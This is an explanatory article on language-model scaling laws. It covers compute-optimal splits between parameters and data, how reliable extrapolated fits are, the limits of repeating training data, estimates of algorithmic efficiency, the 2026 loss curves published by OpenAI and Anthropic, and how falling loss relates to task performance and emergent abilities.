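Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before, but its drop in loss is 30% smaller. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the reducible loss falls by 22% a year. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the total loss then falls by 0.034 in the first year and 0.013 in the fifth. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly three years at that rate. These figures assume that methods and data stay the same.

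### Why an earlier law gave different advice

Two years before Hoffmann's work, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a different way to split compute between model size and text. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The models' loss followed smooth power laws, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They found that the best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text as *C*^0.27. By that rule, ten times as much compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

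Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann estimated that a model of that size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They approximately reproduced the 2020 experiments and then changed the setup one step at a time. On one of their two collections of text, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

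| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the last setup matched Hoffmann's result without lowering the learning rate. The warm-up mattered because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. The smallest models needed extra text to get through it, which made large models look better by comparison.

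Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one. When they took Hoffmann's formula, removed the embeddings from the count and simulated models as small as Kaplan's, they got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. In Porian's experiments, a closely related error, leaving out the last layer, explains between a third and a half of the gap. However, the two accounts start from different figures. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, which his team lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text used in each training step.

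In both explanations, the mistake comes from details that matter in small models but hardly at all in large ones. Kaplan's curves fitted the small runs well, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the mistake.

### The refit of Hoffmann's data

Hoffmann's formula also had a flaw. The team used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, but the constants above imply about 70, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* by Epoch AI's Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They did not have the original data, so to find the cause they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

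Their fit to these points gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and with Hoffmann's other two methods. The original team confirmed that the discrepancy arose mainly because their program averaged the errors of the individual runs instead of adding them up. The resulting number was so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper worsened the fit further.

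The early stop also made the error bars much too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an estimate that precise would take about 600,000 training runs.

The refit supports the rule for dividing compute but changes the forecast. The published and refitted constants both predict a loss of 2.14 at 10²² FLOP, but at 10²⁶ FLOP the published constants predict 1.80 and the refitted ones predict 1.88. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.88 with nearly 40 times less compute. The refit also puts the floor *E* higher, so the reducible loss, which developers could still remove, is 0.06 at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 0.11. With the refitted constants, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 34% instead of 30%.

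*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. This ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text. They accept a higher loss for the same training compute because the model is cheaper to use.

### Forecasts of real training runs

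The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, a simpler formula that uses only compute and a floor *c*, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using its early results, OpenAI predicted the final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and plots the match, but gives no figure for the error.

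Tuning a run of GPT-4's size by trial and error was too expensive, so OpenAI's engineers developed training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, which made the forecast possible. The forecast therefore tested both the power law and how well the engineers had controlled the training process.

Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training records, carried out a more transparent test in 2026. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, the team registered its forecast before a run of 10²³ FLOP. It had fitted its law with 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. That error is small even after allowing for the floor, which makes any percentage error look smaller. On Hoffmann's constants, a 300-fold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 0.44. An error of 0.2%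 is about 0.004, equivalent to misjudging the compute by around 8%.

### How reliable the fits are

The successful forecasts come from teams that used the same carefully controlled training recipe at every size. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that a less careful fit can easily be wrong.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent has a larger effect the further the forecast goes beyond the small runs. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted reducible loss by about 2% over a tenfold increase in compute, but by nearly 10% over a 10,000-fold increase.

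Different curves can also fit the same small runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied Hoffmann's usual fitting procedure to four sets of training runs from earlier research, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But the problem can remain after a proper search. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best fit implied compute needs that differed 75-fold.

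These ratios are so large partly because the loss curve is nearly flat. With Hoffmann's constants, 14 times more compute lowers the reducible loss by only a third. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about the loss of a planned run but badly wrong about the compute needed to reach a chosen loss. Liu needed the second kind of forecast for his date.

Predictions also suffer when researchers train every small model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, as many do. The two reducible terms then shrink together, and since α and β are nearly equal, it is hard to tell from the data which term is responsible for the fall. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,900 small models to measure this effect in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Experiments with more varied ratios gave better predictions in 97% of comparisons. Of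 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for enough variety, though most of these missed by less than a factor of four, which leaves the fit usable. A fit based on a single ratio can still predict the loss of larger models trained at that ratio, but its predictions are poor for a developer who wants to change the ratio, for instance to make a model cheaper to run.

Predictions also depend on the choice of formula. Kaplan's formula had no floor, although his team recognised that the loss must level off before reaching zero. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compared formulas with and without a floor on Pythia, a public series of models. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor, which brought the formula to three constants, cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6%.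 A formula with five constants fit the small models more closely than the three-constant one but predicted the large models less accurately.

The smallest runs may still be useful. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws held even at a few million parameters when they tuned each model rigorously, although an earlier survey had found laws from very small models unreliable. They still advise care in extrapolating these laws. Their result agrees with Porian and colleagues' finding that badly tuned small models had tilted the whole curve in Kaplan's experiments.

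### When fresh text runs out

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every training token is new. If a developer has only 10 trillion tokens and uses each once, the data term stays at 0.094 however large the model becomes, so extra compute cannot bring the loss below about 1.78.

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that a few passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes drops sharply. Their formula replaces *D* with an effective amount of data that approaches a ceiling as the number of passes grows.

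In that formula, more repetition becomes useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does become harmful, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. They trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and added a penalty to Hoffmann's formula. The simplest version of the penalty is

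*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

where *R* is the number of repeat passes, *U* the number of unique tokens and *P* a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model relative to its text, so large models suffer sooner. In their most accurate version, each further pass does more damage than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

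| Law | Parameters | Passes over the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Loss differs by about 0.14 between the first and last rows, which is more than it would fall with a tenfold increase in compute at 10²³ FLOP, using Hoffmann's constants. But Grok 4's training used about 25 million times as much compute as the experiment, so the exact point at which repetition starts to hurt a leading model is uncertain.

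That point also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that predict the forces between atoms. Over 100 passes through a small dataset, the power law held at first and then broke, but it held throughout when the researchers used data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the data.

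*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) extended Hoffmann's formula to cover repeated data and the cost of acquiring text. As text becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given loss uses less text and repeats it more often.

### Changes in data and design

Some parts of the recipe affect the curve more than others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters, has a clearer effect. Hoffmann and colleagues found that AdamW, a newer optimizer, gave a lower final loss than the one used for Gopher. A law fitted with the old optimizer would have overestimated the new model's loss.

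The choice of training text affects the loss more than it affects the best split of compute between model size and data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiments on web text and on code, the exponent for model size was 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes laws that predict loss from the share of each kind of text, so a developer can use small runs to choose a mix.

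OpenAI's record of falling loss spans several generations of models, so it does not follow a single scaling law. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* offers a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, so it can fit a curve whose slope changes. The formula can help when small runs already show signs of the change, but it cannot account for a method that nobody has tried yet.

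## Why the same compute buys more each year

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and developers keep changing theirs. Researchers measure the resulting gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute the old and new recipes need to reach the same loss. If a developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss in 2023 and a third of that in 2024, algorithmic efficiency tripled. Researchers use "algorithmic" loosely, to include better-chosen training text as well as better network designs and optimizers.

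### Adding time to the scaling law

Researchers can estimate the rate of improvement from published models by adding a time term to the formula for loss. In its simplest form, this gives

*L* = *E* + *K*/(*C* × e^(*g*(*t* − *t*₀)))^γ

Here *C* is training compute, *t* is the year of training, *t*₀ is a reference year, and *K* and γ are the constants of an ordinary scaling law. The new constant *g* is the rate at which methods improve. The quantity in the outer brackets is effective compute, and the loss stays the same if effective compute does. So the training compute needed to reach a given loss shrinks by a factor of e^*g* each year and halves every (ln 2)/*g* years.

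In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a fuller version, with separate time terms for parameters and text, to more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over ten years, the efficiency gains at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

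They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. Hoffmann's constants give the same ranking for recent years. A 2.8-fold gain in efficiency lowers the reducible loss by 15%, while a fivefold increase in compute lowers it by 22%.

Newer models are usually also larger, so a fit to historical results can't easily separate the effect of the year from the effect of size. The estimated effect of time also includes anything else that improved over the same period.

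### Gains that grow with scale

Ho's estimate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing important innovations of that period from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another 10-fold, for a total of under 100-fold.

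They then trained three kinds of model at a range of compute budgets to see whether the gains depended on scale. The first was a modern version of the transformer, the network design from 2017 that underlies nearly all large language models. The second was a "retro" transformer without the key improvements made since 2017, and the third was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The improvements to the transformer barely changed the slope of the scaling curve, but the LSTM's curve was shallower. By extending the curves to larger models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

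When two curves have different slopes, the advantage of one design over the other changes with the amount of compute, so no single number can describe it. Suppose the reducible loss of an old design falls as *C*^(−0.12), that of a new design falls as *C*^(−0.15), and the two are equal at 10²⁰ FLOP. The new design saves no compute at that scale, but at 10²⁵ FLOP the old design would need 18 times as much compute to match it.

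Gundlach and colleagues also analyse the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Under Hoffmann's formula, the gain from switching grows with compute. Suppose both rules recommend the same model at 10²⁰ FLOP. The newer rule then needs about a third of the compute to match the loss that the older rule reaches with 10²³ FLOP, and about a fourteenth to match the loss it reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the newer rule takes no extra resources, but a laboratory that trained only small models would see little benefit.

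Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If researchers discover it when runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they will attribute a fourfold gain to algorithms, even though most of that gain appeared because compute grew.

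Davidson shows that the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a company trains a leading model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains rest on the first calculation. He expects the two results to be close if companies measure progress every few months, since training runs grow little in that time.

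The larger figure suits forecasts that assume training runs will keep growing, while the smaller one suits forecasts of what better methods could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is Davidson's concern. In either case, a scaling law fitted to one year's small models cannot show how much compute a new method will save in the next year's large models. Finding out requires training models of several sizes and checking whether the gap between the old and new methods widens.

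### Falling prices

The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

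These are the costs of running a trained model, so they don't measure algorithmic efficiency in training. Cheaper chips and shorter answers both lower the cost of answering a question. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more text, which is a less efficient use of training compute. With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could match its loss if it trained on 2.8 times as much text. Each answer would take about half as much compute, but training would take 40% more. Benchmark scores also improve through post-training.

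### The bend in OpenAI's loss

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are an unusually good test of these ideas, because they cover four years of one company's models on the same text. They give the loss of 13 base models, meaning models after pretraining and before post-training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news with those in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

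| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in their analysis for METR, date the shift from slow to fast decline to February 2026. They left the unreleased model out of their fit. The size of the speed-up depends on how one fits the trend. METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold, with the sevenfold figure in between, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

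Steady growth would have produced a curve of the opposite shape, with loss falling by less each year. Compute has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. With Hoffmann's exponent, that growth would cut the reducible loss by about a third each year. Starting from 0.40, the loss would fall by 0.14 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

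Inverting the formula gives the growth in effective compute that would produce the two slopes METR found. The answer depends on the floor *E* for OpenAI's code, which is unknown. The figures below assume Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 and a loss of 0.90 at the start of 2026:

| Assumed floor | Growth per year that gives the earlier slope | Growth per year that gives the later slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 5-fold |
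| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.0-fold | 160-fold |

The earlier slope is far too shallow in every row to match the industry's trend. Effective compute across the industry was growing about 15-fold a year, but OpenAI's loss fell as if its own effective compute had at most doubled each year. The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from Hoffmann's, but it would have to be at most about a quarter as large to explain the gap. The later slope could be anywhere from below the industry's trend to far above it. An explanation of the bend therefore has to account for the slow progress in the years before it as well as the faster progress in the months after.

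A line through OpenAI's releases reflects which models it chose to build as well as the state of its methods, and those choices explain part of the flatness. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI was getting its gains from post-training in those years, and it trained GPT-5 with about half the compute it used for GPT-4.5.

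### Problems with the measurement

Some of the bend could come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary and therefore longer tokens on average. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model of unchanged ability would show a loss about 0.05 higher, which is more than two years of progress at the earlier pace. An uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement in 2024 and 2025, but it could not explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

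OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The size probably matters little, because every model predicts the same passages, so an unlucky choice affects them all similarly. A biased test set would be more serious. Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their general improvement.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He tested them on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and used only text from after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so models that predicted code well generally predicted the rest well too.

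This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain most of the bend, but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov averaged three datasets for each kind of text and found weaker correlations for some individual datasets, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset of one company's code. Ivanov also tested no OpenAI models, so we can't use his data to detect a change in OpenAI's training mix in 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

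Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, 2026. Since they come from a different body of code, an error in OpenAI's test would not affect them. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
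| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, so percentages make a fairer comparison than absolute slopes. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from March 2023 to April 2026. Among released models, it fell a further 5% by the autumn, somewhat faster than before. With unreleased models included, it fell a further 10% by November, or about 17% a year, which matches OpenAI's pace since February. That yearly rate is somewhat too high, because Anthropic must have finished Mythos Preview some time before releasing it, so the actual interval was longer.

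Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of that difference may be because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before then. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss of the best released models fell by 24% at Anthropic and 16% at OpenAI. These figures don't rank the two companies, because their floors may differ, but OpenAI's steep fall has not clearly taken it further than steady progress would have.

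### Delayed scaling

A company that catches up after a long delay would produce such a curve. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that a model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. gw also says that OpenAI had earlier struggled to scale up its pretraining, and treats this as common knowledge in the industry.

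The later dates also fit. gw infers that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months each. That leaves time for a series of increasingly large runs that partly overlap. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report.

Scale-dependent methods would make the catching up more abrupt. If researchers invent several such methods while the company's runs are stuck at one size, they would see only a small benefit from each. When the company then trains a much larger model, all the benefits grow together, on top of the gain from the extra compute. The loss might fall by more than researchers would have predicted by adding up the results of the small experiments.

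gw's case rests on public remarks, inferred dates and what people in the industry take for granted. It includes no figure for the compute behind any of the models. It also says nothing about why Anthropic's loss might have sped up in the same year, although the weaker evidence for that speed-up makes this less of a problem.

### Better methods and AI-assisted research

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that methods account for much of its progress. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is at least five times as high.

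Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capability, making total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. In his view, a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Training compute could also grow while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic went from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP between two models, McCandlish's statement would still be true, but much of the fall in loss would be due to compute.

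AI systems may be speeding up the search for better methods. In *Updates from METR report*, written ten days before OpenAI's figures appeared, Davidson (2026) argues that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress by adding research labour, while compute kept growing at the same rate. He allows that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well.

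Doubling the pace of research would not be enough to produce METR's sevenfold change. If methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and compute still grows fivefold, effective compute grows 45-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The reducible loss then declines only 1.4 times as fast. AI assistance also spread through the companies gradually, which should bend the curve gradually. The fit doesn't rule out a gradual bend, because two straight lines always meet at a sharp corner, even when the underlying change is smooth.

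Outsiders cannot check most of the direct evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR writes that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

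### No matching bend in general capability

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break at the time when OpenAI's base models appear to have suddenly begun improving several times as fast. In a research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason. Models also differ in how effectively they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem. Progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes, and the balance between this progress and improvement in the base models has shifted over time at OpenAI.

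This would fit OpenAI's history. Long reasoning could have raised the indices in 2024 and 2025, and better base models could have taken over in 2026, keeping the overall trend fairly straight. Ivanov found that in the open models he studied, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. But the explanation works only if one kind of progress slowed down just as the other sped up, and METR presents it as a hypothesis. An error in OpenAI's loss figures would also explain why the indices show no bend.

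### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is each model's training compute. On the plot that Raschka asked for, the 2026 models would lie on the same curve as the earlier ones if OpenAI just trained larger models, and well below it if the training recipe improved.

Such a plot would still not show how much of the improvement depends on scale. To find out, OpenAI could use its 2026 recipe to train a model with GPT-4's compute and compare its loss with GPT-4's, which is Davidson's second calculation. The further the new model's loss fell below GPT-4's, the less the improvement would depend on larger training runs.

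OpenAI could answer most doubts about the measurement by publishing loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer, for code and several kinds of recent writing. It would also help to know when each pretraining run ended and which runs failed, since release dates depend on commercial timing as well as research progress. AI's contribution is harder to isolate, because that would require records of which improvements came from AI-led work and estimates of how long people would have needed to find them.

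Further losses from the same companies will also help tell the explanations apart. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its decline should slow once it has used up the stored research and spare compute. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the decline should stay steep, and Anthropic's should become as clear as OpenAI's.

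## From lower loss to performance on tasks

People who use a model care less about its loss than about whether it can complete tasks, such as getting a sum right or writing a program that runs. A developer who knew the next model's loss to three decimal places would still have to estimate how often it would complete such tasks. As loss falls smoothly, a test score can rise suddenly, rise slowly, or even drop.

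### Small gains and sudden jumps

Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and a model's mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%.

If each step is a single token, and the model picks tokens with the probabilities it assigns to them, the connection with loss is exact:

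success = e^(−*n* × loss per step)

Here *n* is the number of steps. The formula gives these values:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |

Loss falls by two-thirds between the first two rows, but the success rate on ten-step tasks rises by only 11 percentage points. The much smaller fall in loss from 0.22 to 0.05 adds 49 points. A model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, and anyone who saw only that score would conclude that it lacked the ability.

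The same thing happens when compute grows steadily. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss per step by 30%, the rate that Hoffmann's formula gives for reducible loss. A model that starts with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes the ten-step task 0.1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 3% with 100 times as much compute, 19% with 10,000 times as much, and 44% with a million times as much.

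Models often do better on real tasks than the formula predicts, because a model that notices a wrong step can correct it. Mistakes also cluster in certain tasks. A model with 80% accuracy per step would complete 80% of tasks if it got every step right on those and every step wrong on the rest. The formula shows how a jump can arise, but not how large it would be on a real test.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

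Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases that looked like real jumps in performance. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models alone could not predict it. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply.

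Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. The arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, they also found that the small models were right slightly more often than chance, a difference that the original test had too few questions to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

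This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, so a small model trained on more text could show an ability that Wei and colleagues had associated with large ones. On some tasks, though, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain level, even when Du and colleagues used a continuous metric.

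Some jumps in performance come from the design of the network. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a reasoning task called the retrieval problem at a given level of difficulty. A more lenient metric would not help a network with too few layers. But someone who knew the minimum could tell in advance which models had a chance of succeeding, so a real jump can still be predictable.

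Chance in training is a bigger problem for forecasters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs learn a task and others don't, with few in between. A larger share of runs succeed as models grow, so the average over many runs can rise gradually even though no single run improves gradually. A company that trains its largest model once gets only one of those runs, and the average may not predict its result.

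For a forecaster, the most useful point in Schaeffer's reply is that a finer metric can reveal progress before a model can complete a task. But someone who needs a correct sum can't use one that is nearly correct. To predict when models will produce correct sums, the forecaster must also know how getting closer to the right answer affects the chance of getting it exactly right.

### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

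Many benchmarks are multiple-choice and count a question as right if the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that these scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, while loss depends only on the probability it gives to the text that actually came next.

An invented example with four options shows the effect:

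| Where the probability goes | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most tempting wrong option | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Other two options together | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Everything not on the list | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer fits, so it gives the correct option more probability, and the loss on that option falls from 2.30 to 1.61. But it gives a plausible wrong option even more probability, so it gets the question wrong where the smaller model got it right.

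Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but it doesn't help if the test's designers chose wrong answers to which a model at a certain stage systematically assigns high probability. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers will change with compute.

### Methods for predicting a score

The most common method is to predict the planned model's loss from its compute, then use existing models to estimate the score that goes with that loss. Meta did this for Llama 3, predicting the loss on correct answers and using an S-shaped curve to convert it to a score. It extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

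Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters and used the formula

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*Q* is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose *Q* is 30% and α is 0.2. Ten times as much compute multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.63, which raises *Q* to 47%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 62%.

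This formula has the same form as the one for the ten-step task, provided the loss per step follows a power law that falls to zero. Krajewski and colleagues leave open why their formula works, but suggest that the reason may be the mix of easy and hard questions in each benchmark.

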